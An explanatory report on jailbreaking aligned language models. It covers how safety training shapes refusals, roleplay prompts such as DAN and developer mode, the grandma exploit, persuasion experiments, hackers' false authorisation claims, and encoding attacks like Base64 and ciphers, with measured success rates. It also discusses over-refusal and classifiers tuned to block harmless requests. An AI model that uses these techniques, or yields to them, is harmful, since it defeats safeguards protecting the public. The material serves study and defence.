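# Jailbreaks of aligned language models, from roleplay prompts to adversarial suffixes, and what they show about safety training

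## What is a jailbreak, and what does it get past?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its safety training or safeguards should prevent. It is usually ordinary text typed into a chat window. The user takes a request that the model would decline if asked plainly, and rewords it or surrounds it with other text until the model answers. The companies behind chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train them to decline some requests, such as those for help making weapons or breaking into computers. People have found ways past that training since the first of these products appeared in late 2022.

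The word "jailbreak" is older than chatbots. It may have started with tools for breaking out of a Unix "jail", the part of the file system to which the chroot command confines a program. Owners of iPhones and PlayStation Portables later used it for removing the maker's restrictions from their devices. A jailbroken phone runs altered software, but a jailbroken chat model has the same weights as before (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output), and only the text it receives is different. The way developers build these models explains much of why a change of wording can be enough.

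### How a chat model comes to refuse

The first stage is pretraining, on a huge body of text from websites, books and code. The model's task is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, describe the goal more generally: a language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of text. For an answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ to a prompt $x$, that probability is the product of the single steps:

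$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer already written. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions, since web pages contain both. It can also reproduce a good deal of dangerous material from its pretraining text.

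Suppose a company offers a cooking assistant and wants it never to give a recipe for soup. In this report, soup is a harmless stand-in for whatever a real developer forbids. The pretraining text contained thousands of soup recipes, so the pretrained model produces them easily, and the company has to train it not to.

The second stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the next-token training on the answers. This turns a model that continues documents into one that responds to requests, and it is the first stage that trains the model to refuse. To make a model refuse requests about soup, for example, developers pair requests for minestrone with "Sorry, I can't help with soup" and requests for bread with a bread recipe. In both cases, the training objective is to raise the probability of the answer in the data.

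*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that refusal examples often need to make up only about 5% of the training data for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Experimenters often use more. For *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three open, pretrained-only models on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Some developers have used no safety data at all. According to *TuCo* (2025), the makers of the open models Mistral and Vicuna tuned them only to follow instructions, while Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma had safety data in the mix. A successful attack on a model tuned without safety data has therefore had little safety training to get past.

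In the third stage, developers train on preferences between answers. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, had people compare its outputs, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to shift the fine-tuned model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In later variants, another AI model supplies some or all of the comparisons.

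A popular shortcut does without the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) counts among the widely used methods, works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a chosen one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

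where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. The quantity falls when the chosen answer gains probability compared with the rejected one. For the cooking assistant, the chosen answer to a request for minestrone is the refusal and the rejected answer is the recipe.

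The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two sources of refusals for training a small language model. The model assigned low probability to refusals written by people, and training on them made it refuse too much and lose other skills. Refusals that the model itself had generated, when instructed to refuse, had neither side effect. So the training mostly had to make a kind of response the model could already produce more likely in the right places, and it went worse when it also had to teach a new way of talking.

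### A tendency and not a rule

Safety training, meaning everything after pretraining that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. It adds no component that checks requests against a list. InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in the extra training. If a user asks the cooking assistant for minestrone, the first token of its answer might be "Sorry" with an invented probability of 0.97 and "Sure" with 0.01, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The software picks one token and adds it to the text the model uses to predict the next. An answer that opens with "Sorry" will therefore usually continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" may well continue with the recipe.

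One method of building training data depends on the same model sometimes refusing a harmful prompt and sometimes complying with it. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on safety training across many languages, researchers sampled three answers from a model for each harmful prompt. They could form a natural preference pair whenever the samples included both a refusal and an unsafe answer.

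Written instructions do not turn the tendency into a rule either. Many chat products begin each conversation with a system prompt, text from the developer that the user normally does not see. A well-known one for Llama 2 tells the model to be helpful "while being safe" and to leave out harmful or illegal content. But a system prompt is just more text at the start of the input, so later text can reverse its effect on the probabilities. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C stresses that "there is only ever 'next token'" inside a language model, with no separate channels for instructions and data.

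A model that learns to refuse from examples may also refuse harmless requests, often because they look like harmful ones. This is called over-refusal. In the data for *How I Aligned Your Model*, the harmful prompts were often one-sentence tasks beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain". Without a correction, almost all the short tasks in the safety data would have been paired with refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse requests because of their form. The researchers therefore added harmless requests in the same form, keeping some of the sensitive wording. The cooking assistant also needs examples of this kind, or it may refuse harmless requests such as how to get soup out of a carpet.

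### Filters around the model

Some developers add a second layer around the trained model, called a safeguard classifier. This is a separate model, or a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity, and it screens what goes in or comes out and can block it. It checks each exchange, but it is also a trained system and makes mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 (released by Anthropic in June 2026), the user gets a notice and the request goes to a different model. Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin.

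Most of the history of jailbreaks concerns the first layer, the trained tendency to refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in tests against Claude, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the built-in safety training alone, and 4.4% succeeded when first-generation classifiers were added as a second layer. To jailbreak a filtered system, an attacker must get the model to answer and also get the answer past the filter.

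### Two neighbours: prompt injection and fine-tuning

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something the developer forbids. In the most worrying form of prompt injection, the attacker is a third party whose text ends up in front of the model, and the victim is the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which includes a CV with a hidden line telling the model to approve it. That line asks for nothing harmful, so safety training does not block it.

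Willison (2024), a programmer who did much to popularise the term "prompt injection", wrote a post complaining that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. Usage has not settled. The US standards agency NIST classes jailbreaking as "direct" prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes from the user, and Willison calls that a misclassification. The confusion is understandable, because both attacks depend on the model treating all its input as one stream of text. But who is attacking whom matters for defence, because training a model to refuse a user's harmful requests does not protect that user from instructions a third party has hidden in a document.

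The other related attack is fine-tuning that removes refusals. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models. The attacker changes the model itself, which is closer to what phone owners meant by "jailbreak". In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that training on as few as ten harmful examples could remove refusals almost entirely. They point out that this danger would remain even if no prompt could jailbreak a model.

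Their result also suggests that safety training had taught the model to refuse without removing what it knew. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model the contents of a forbidden field, so if it gives detailed answers across that field afterwards, it must have had the knowledge already. Jailbreaks by prompt are more direct evidence of this, since they don't change the model's weights at all.

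### Terms for comparing attacks

Jailbreaks vary in how many forbidden requests they work on. One odd phrasing might get the cooking assistant to give a recipe for gazpacho and nothing else. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so the same method yields recipes for minestrone, ramen and borscht. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing the safeguards of leading AI companies, Davies explains that testers care most about universal jailbreaks because a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model. A universal jailbreak gives reliable help throughout, while a single toxic reply gives very little. To test its first classifiers, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. Willison was disappointed by that rule, since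 a method that worked on some of the ten would still have exposed a serious gap.

In June 2026 the distinction became politically important. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic cut off all users, because of a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called this a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and objected that such a finding did not justify withdrawing a product. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that reading, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described the severity as contested. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the report, said that the model had refused to review code for security problems but had complied when asked simply to fix the code, which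 she considered the intended behavior. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Part of the dispute was over whether this was a jailbreak at all. The definition cannot settle that alone, because it depends on what the safeguards should prevent, and people disagreed about that.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of a given output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Everyone has white-box access to models whose weights are public, but commercial chatbots normally give only black-box access. Shayegani and colleagues note intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

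An attack made on one model can also work on another, which is called transfer. Without transfer, keeping a model closed would protect it well. But an attacker can develop a jailbreak on an open model, with full access to its gradients, and then try it on a closed one. Shayegani and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker first trains a substitute model on the target's answers. The attack may not transfer, and how often it does has to be measured.

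To compare results, researchers report an attack success rate: the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. If $J$ is 1 when the judge counts answer $y_i$ to request $x_i$ as harmful and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ requests

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, y_i)$$

An attack that gets 45 recipes out of 60 requests for soup has a success rate of 75%. The judge may be a person or another model, and the choice affects the rate. A judge that checks only whether the model refused will give full credit for a useless recipe. A strict yes-or-no judge can make the opposite mistake and give no credit for half a recipe. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026), researchers ran 3,312 test cases against GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and got a yes-or-no success rate of 22.6%. They considered this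 too low because it left out answers that leaked part of the forbidden information. The rate also depends on which requests are tested and how many tries the attacker gets at each, so two published rates are comparable only when the judge, the requests and the number of tries all match.

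## How did the first roleplay jailbreaks work?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by the end of that day users had found several ways around its refusals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected them in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. Most of them placed the request in a made-up situation. Some users asked for the forbidden information as part of a story or a poem, and some told ChatGPT that it was acting a part. Others invented an official reason, claiming that ChatGPT was in a "filter improvement mode" or that researchers needed samples of how an AI should not reply. A user of the cooking assistant could similarly get a minestrone recipe in the form of dialogue by asking for a scene in which an old chef teaches an apprentice to make the soup.

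Some attempts failed, including one by a user who claimed to need the details to make a novel accurate. Mowshowitz also saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards. He still concluded that if a system has a capability, people will find a way to use it, however much its maker tunes the outputs. One day of screenshots did show that people with no special tools could get ChatGPT to give forbidden answers by rewording the question, but it could not establish his conclusion as a general law.

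Users could also build up a fiction over several messages. Willison described proposing an "opposites world" to ChatGPT, discussing what a good character might do there, and then asking for worse and worse ideas once it began to answer. He noted that people were calling this process "jailbreaking".

### DAN and its successors

The best-known of these fictions is DAN, short for "do anything now". A 22-year-old college student who gave his name only as Walker invented it. He told Business Insider that the idea came to him while scrolling through a Reddit forum full of deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), he wanted something milder, a ChatGPT that would be its "real self". His prompt told ChatGPT to pretend to be a different AI that had escaped the usual rules. In that role it gave opinions on Hitler, named the CIA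 as Kennedy's killer and predicted to the minute when runaway AI would arrive.

The first prompt more likely appeared in December 2022 than in January 2023. *A Review of "Do Anything Now" Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2025) dates it to around January, but the Post, which interviewed Walker, traces it to a Reddit post in December, and Know Your Meme, a website on internet culture, dates the third version to January 9.

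Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Walker told the Post that at one point merely asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough. DAN 5.0, which a user called SessionGloomy posted on February 4, 2023, added a game. The persona began with 35 points (which the prompt called "tokens"), lost four for every refusal, and would cease to exist at zero. The threat was empty, since no user can switch ChatGPT off, but many people reported that it made ChatGPT resume the persona after dropping it.

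Three days later users posted DAN 6.0 and a shorter version called SAM, for "Simple DAN". Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* describes a test from about that time, after OpenAI had apparently updated ChatGPT. ChatGPT still agreed to play DAN but declined the reporters' requests "even as DAN", so it could adopt the persona without abandoning its rules.

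OpenAI declined to comment to either outlet. According to a passage that Willison quoted in March 2023, OpenAI responded to jailbreaks in part by having one chatbot generate attacks on another, and its researchers added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data.

### Developer mode and the grandmother

Other prompts falsely told ChatGPT that a "developer mode" was on, as if OpenAI itself had lifted the restrictions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this privilege escalation in *Do Anything Now*, a study of jailbreak prompts shared online. The term comes from computer security, where it means gaining powers that an ordinary user should not have. The developer-mode prompts they collected, the first from February 2023, usually also told ChatGPT to disregard earlier instructions, claimed that its knowledge was out of date, and required it to make up an answer if it had none. With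 these additions, the prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the plain DAN prompts.

A model told to make things up may give a partly invented answer, so a screenshot of that answer shows only that the model didn't refuse.

The "grandma exploit" spread in April 2023. Kotaku's *People Are Using A 'Grandma Exploit' To Break AI* explains that users asked a chatbot to play a dead grandmother who had known some dangerous secret. The affectionate setting gave the character a reason to recite it. OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023) records that Clyde, a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, gave out instructions for napalm, methamphetamine and malware in this way. The exploit relied on a character who would plausibly give the answer, rather than on a rule-breaking persona or a threat.

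When one layer of fiction failed, users added another. Gizmodo reported a version in which the grandmother was a character in a film script. Clyde refused another user's request for a cartoon episode, but complied when the user said that the characters would make the forbidden thing and discourage others from making it. A disclaimer inside the story was apparently enough to make the story resemble acceptable writing.

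### What the parts of such a prompt do

Most of these prompts consist of a few parts in different combinations. All of them work on the probabilities of the next token.

A persona changes whose words the model is predicting. Stories, scripts and forum games in the pretraining text contain many characters who don't follow the narrator's rules. A refusal is less likely after a description of an AI with no restrictions than after a plain question. Training to follow instructions also makes a refusal less likely, since the user has asked for the character. *Jailbroken* (2023) describes this as competition between training objectives.

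In some jailbreaks, the user keeps the request the same but claims to have permission to make it. A request can be acceptable from some people and not others. If the cooking assistant's maker allows soup recipes for hospital kitchens, training should make the model more willing to help a hospital cook. But anyone can claim to be one, and the model can't check. In *Summon a demon and bind it*, a study of people who attack language models, one interviewee described getting past a content filter by announcing an administrator's override in capital letters.

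A prompt that requires a set answer format controls how the reply begins. According to CNBC (2023), DAN prompts made ChatGPT answer twice, once as itself and once as DAN. The model can give its usual refusal in the first answer. The second answer comes after that refusal and begins with a label for a different speaker, so refusing again would break the pattern the user set up.

The penalty makes refusal fit the story less well. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Post roughly that DAN 5.0 worked because ChatGPT was predicting the most probable next word, and a plausible reply to a death threat is to act afraid and comply. The text only had to resemble others in which a threatened character gives in, so the prompt could work without the model fearing anything.

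The history cannot show which part of a roleplay prompt contributed most to its success, because users usually changed several parts at once and reported the versions that worked. Larger collections of prompts and controlled experiments give a better idea.

### What people shared, and how well it worked

Shen and colleagues collected prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three prompt-sharing websites, and added two existing datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly by the labels users had put on their own posts, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", and then reviewed the prompts by hand. The often quoted figure of 15,140 is the total number of prompts they collected, of which 1,405, about 9%, were jailbreaks. As a check, three people independently sorted a sample of 400 prompts into jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, and agreed almost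 every time.

Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% posted only one, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Some treated jailbreaking as a puzzle, including Alex Albert, a 22-year-old student whom Fortune (2023) profiled as a prolific jailbreak writer. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he objected to ChatGPT's political biases and wanted to help programmers by exposing its failures. Jailbreaking took little skill. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied 92 people of varied expertise as they wrote jailbreak prompts, and according to the review of DAN, even non-experts had some success through trial and error.

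Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreak prompts by how few edits would turn one into another. Only 11 of the resulting 131 groups had nine or more prompts. The largest groups included DAN and its near copies, developer-mode prompts, and prompts with two speakers, the second of whom always contradicts the first. Others set up a fictional world and placed the request inside it, declared the conversation an exception to the usual ethical rules, or demanded profanity in every sentence. Most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story, so a filter that blocked roleplay would also block a lot of harmless use.

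The researchers then tested five prompts from each of the 11 families. They used GPT-4 to write 30 questions for each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked each model every question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 samples per model. An answer counted as a success if it addressed the question rather than refusing or merely describing the topic.

| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
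|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The first column is high because the 13 areas include legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which the policy restricted but the models often helped with anyway. Shen and colleagues call political lobbying the most vulnerable area, but GPT-3.5 answered 97% of those questions without a jailbreak and only 90% with one, because with some personas it kept to the role so closely that it declined the task. The effect of jailbreaks is clearer for illegal activity, where GPT-3.5 answered 5% of plain questions, 52% with an average jailbreak and 100% with the best one.

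People had written most of the prompts for ChatGPT, but the best ones succeeded more than nine times in ten on models from other developers. The length of the prompts mattered less than their writers seem to have believed. Longer prompts did slightly better, but the correlation was weak and could easily have arisen by chance.

### How long the prompts lasted

The original DAN family circulated for 276 days, from January to October 2023. The 11 large families lasted 208 days on average, and the small ones 42. These figures measure how long people kept posting the prompts, not how long the prompts worked. The DAN review describes early prompts as "functional" for more than 240 days, but Shen and colleagues say only that the earliest of five highly effective prompts stayed online that long.

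Shen and colleagues tested three dated versions of GPT-3.5. Jailbreak prompts succeeded on average 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version. Over the same months, the success rate for questions asked without a jailbreak prompt did not fall. The November version also refused to add one and one when the question came with an old jailbreak prompt. The researchers suspect an undisclosed safeguard, and the pattern suggests that it responded more to the wording of known jailbreaks than to harm in the request. Small changes got around it. When the researchers put random typos into 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%.

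### Ordinary persuasion, tested with controls

Experiments at the Wharton School changed one feature of a request at a time. In the first study, *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, using matched pairs of prompts with and without each tactic. In the authority pair, the user claimed that either a famous AI developer or an unknown man with no knowledge of AI had said the model would help. The request was either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. Across 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, the tactics raised compliance from 33% to 72%. The increase was similar for both requests, from 28% to 67% for insults and from 39% to 77% for drugs, according to *These psychological tricks can get LLMs to respond to "forbidden" prompts*.

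The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked each about six regulated substances, with 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, tactic and version, or 126,000 in all. Another model scored each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer, and the researchers checked its scores against those of two people. The tactics raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

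| Tactic | What the user adds | Insults, 2025 | Drugs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's backing | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | A milder request first | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | A shortage of time | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | A claim that others do it | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
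| Unity | A family bond | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

In the 2026 study, every tactic raised compliance on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The reasoning models sometimes identified the tactic, and one wrote in its reasoning that "the user is trying to butter me up". The smaller overall effect suggests that newer models resist these tactics better, although the two studies also used different requests and scoring.

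Meincke and colleagues think the models learned these responses from human text, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and from human raters who rewarded socially agreeable answers. They call the behaviour "parahuman" and admit that they do not know exactly why it occurs. Their control prompts suggest a broader sensitivity to wording, because wording meant as neutral sometimes increased compliance more than the tactics did. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o mini complied with between 2% and 90% of the insult requests that contained no persuasion tactic, depending on the version. The version that reached 90% presented the request as part of a study and said that an insult was fine. Commitment is a special case, because the conversation already contains an answer to a similar request, which the model can continue.

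The 2026 result is narrower than its headline suggests, because the researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Persuasion clearly increases compliance in these borderline cases, but the experiment did not test requests that a model always refuses.

### What real attackers type

By 2026 researchers had far more elaborate attacks, but criminals often didn't need them. In August 2026 Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from hackers who used coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, as Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains. Talos found that most of the time the user simply claimed to be allowed to do the task, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

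One of the most common claims was that the user owned the machines under attack. Other users described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a programme in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Some saved a general authorisation or a persona in settings files that the tool read at the start of each session, which is the same method as DAN. Others split a job into harmless-looking pieces or replaced incriminating verbs with neutral ones.

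The claims did not always work for a whole project. One user said he was testing the defences of his home network and got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object when it emerged that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already delivered the basic tool. In another case, a model called a mass-mailing scheme "phishing-adjacent", but withdrew its objection when the operator said the recipients were former users of his own site. It even offered an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers.

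These logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and Talos doesn't give an overall refusal rate, so we can't tell how often such claims fail. More capable groups use the same approach. Google Cloud reports that a hacking group it tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while looking for weaknesses in routers and other devices. Real auditors describe their work in much the same words, so a model that refused everyone who used them would be of little use to auditors.

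## Why does safety training leave these gaps?

In 2023 people got forbidden answers out of GPT-4 by encoding a request, translating it into Zulu, or asking for a reply that opened with a certain phrase. These jailbreaks used no story and no false claim about the user. In *Jailbroken*, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, traced such failures to how developers train chat models and proposed two causes, which researchers still call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

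### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but they compete when a prompt makes a refusal look like an implausible continuation or a failure to follow instructions.

One way to arrange this is prefix injection, in which the user tells the model how to begin its answer. Suppose someone asks the cooking assistant for a minestrone recipe and tells it to open with a cheerful sentence agreeing to help. Training penalises models for ignoring harmless instructions like the one about the opening, so the model writes the sentence. In the pretraining data, a refusal hardly ever comes right after such a sentence, so the most probable continuation is the recipe.

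Refusal suppression relies more on instruction following. The user sets style rules, such as a ban on apologies, that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. No single rule is objectionable, but together they make the words that normally start a refusal less likely. Once the model has started its response another way, it tends to continue that way. The DAN prompts combined both methods by giving dense instructions for playing the character and requiring a label at the start of its answers.

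The conflict also appears in the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT it was, in simplified form,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalizes moving away from $p_{\text{ref}}$, the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The third term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text $z$, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights.

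Only the first term rewards refusals as such, and the second can penalize them heavily. Suppose the earlier model refused a plain request for soup with probability 0.3, and a request with the cheerful opening with probability 0.001. If we count only the choice between refusing and complying, raising the first probability to 0.97 produces a divergence of about 1.0, and raising the second to 0.97 produces one of about 6.6. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why refusals are hardest to train where the earlier model was almost certain to comply. *Jailbroken* concludes that some trade-off is inherent in this way of training, and that a full solution might have to start in pretraining.

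### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining data are far larger and more varied than safety data, so a model learns many skills that no safety example uses. Generalisation is mismatched when the model can follow requests in some unusual kind of input but its refusal training does not extend to it.

The standard example is Base64, a common way of writing computer data as plain letters, digits and a few symbols. A request for minestrone in Base64 looks like a random string, but pretraining data contains enough Base64 that a large model can decode the request and follow it. The soup requests that the cooking assistant's developers paired with refusals, however, were in readable English. If training hasn't raised the probability of "Sorry" after an encoded request, the model may answer it as readily as it would a request for bread.

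The same reasoning applies to Morse code, Pig Latin, sensitive words split into pieces, and requests in other languages. A user can also leave the request undisguised and bury it among a dozen random instructions, or ask for the answer in a data format that did not appear in the safety examples.

The researchers inferred this explanation from the models' behaviour. They could not check what the safety data left out, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published it, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

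### How the two ideas did in tests

The researchers attacked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all from the spring of 2023. Their first set of 32 requests combined the 16 harmful examples in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 with 16 adapted from Anthropic's data on attacks by human testers. A model that answered these was failing on requests its maker had specifically considered. The researchers tried 30 methods, including the plain request as a control, and sorted the replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. They did not grade the answers for accuracy or usefulness.

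| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| The same with a neutral greeting as the prefix | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| The same with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| AIM, a popular roleplay prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Largest combination | 94% | 81% |
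| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The reversed rules are a good control because they change only the prompt's instructions, not its length or form. With them, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers, down from eight. The evidence for prefix injection is weaker. Prefix injection worked on about seven requests and the neutral greeting on about two, but luck could explain part of that difference, and Claude resisted both.

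Base64 prompts worked far better when the model's answer was encoded too. The researchers think this is because what the model has already written influences whether it goes on to refuse, which is also why prefix injection works. So Base64, the best-known case of mismatched generalisation, works partly because of competing objectives.

The largest combination used prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64, and limits on style and format. To check that they hadn't fitted it to the 32 requests, the researchers had GPT-4 write more and kept 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. They did not look at these new requests until they had the results. The combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

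None of the roleplay attacks succeeded on Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful roleplay. Claude refused even a harmless question inside those prompts. But for each of the 32 forbidden requests, at least one other attack got it to answer.

### Why a larger model is not automatically safer

*Jailbroken* argues that scale alone won't close these gaps, because a larger model still has competing objectives and each new skill is one more thing that safety training has to cover. AIM succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and still succeeded on 75% with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost immune to Base64 because it couldn't read it, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read Base64 and often complied. GPT-4 mostly garbled ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, but the researchers thought GPT-5 might not.

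Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested this on a larger scale. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 199 questions from each of 11 areas, in English and Chinese, using various codes. The system prompt told the model that it was an expert in the code, explained how the code worked, and gave three encoded examples of harmful answers. When the researchers replaced each English letter with the number that represents it in ASCII, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 72.1% of the time on average and GPT-3.5 23.7%. With a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter three places, GPT-3.5 produced no sensible replies in a sample of 50, while 94% of GPT-4's were sensible. On questions about crime, 73.4% of GPT-4's answers in that cipher were unsafe.

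Small models still get this accidental protection. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the open models it tested could decode ROT13, and that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could not decode Base64 either. When a model can't decode the prompt, a low attack success rate doesn't measure its safety training.

An attacker can also invent a code and teach it to the model in the prompt, so the attack does not depend on what the model saw in pretraining. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) generated codes at random and adjusted their difficulty to suit each model. The method succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 86.3% of a standard set of harmful requests.

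Greater capability can also help the defence, if developers train the model to use it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1, one of its first models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI argued that earlier models had to infer the safety rules from many labelled examples, and that this produced poorly placed boundaries. It therefore trained o1 on the text of its policies and on reasoning that applied them. In the paper's main example, o1 decodes a request written in ROT13 as part of its reasoning, finds that the policy forbids it, and refuses. Later models did learn to read ROT13, as predicted, but in this example the skill led to a refusal.

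That was a single example, which OpenAI chose. A few months later, *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) found that 469 of 1,583 harmful prompts got past OpenAI's newer reasoning model o4-mini with three or more different ciphers. The ready-made codes of 2023 have since become much less effective against the best models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports success rates of 0.2% or less for fixed encodings, ciphers and roleplay.

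### Can a weaker system guard a stronger one?

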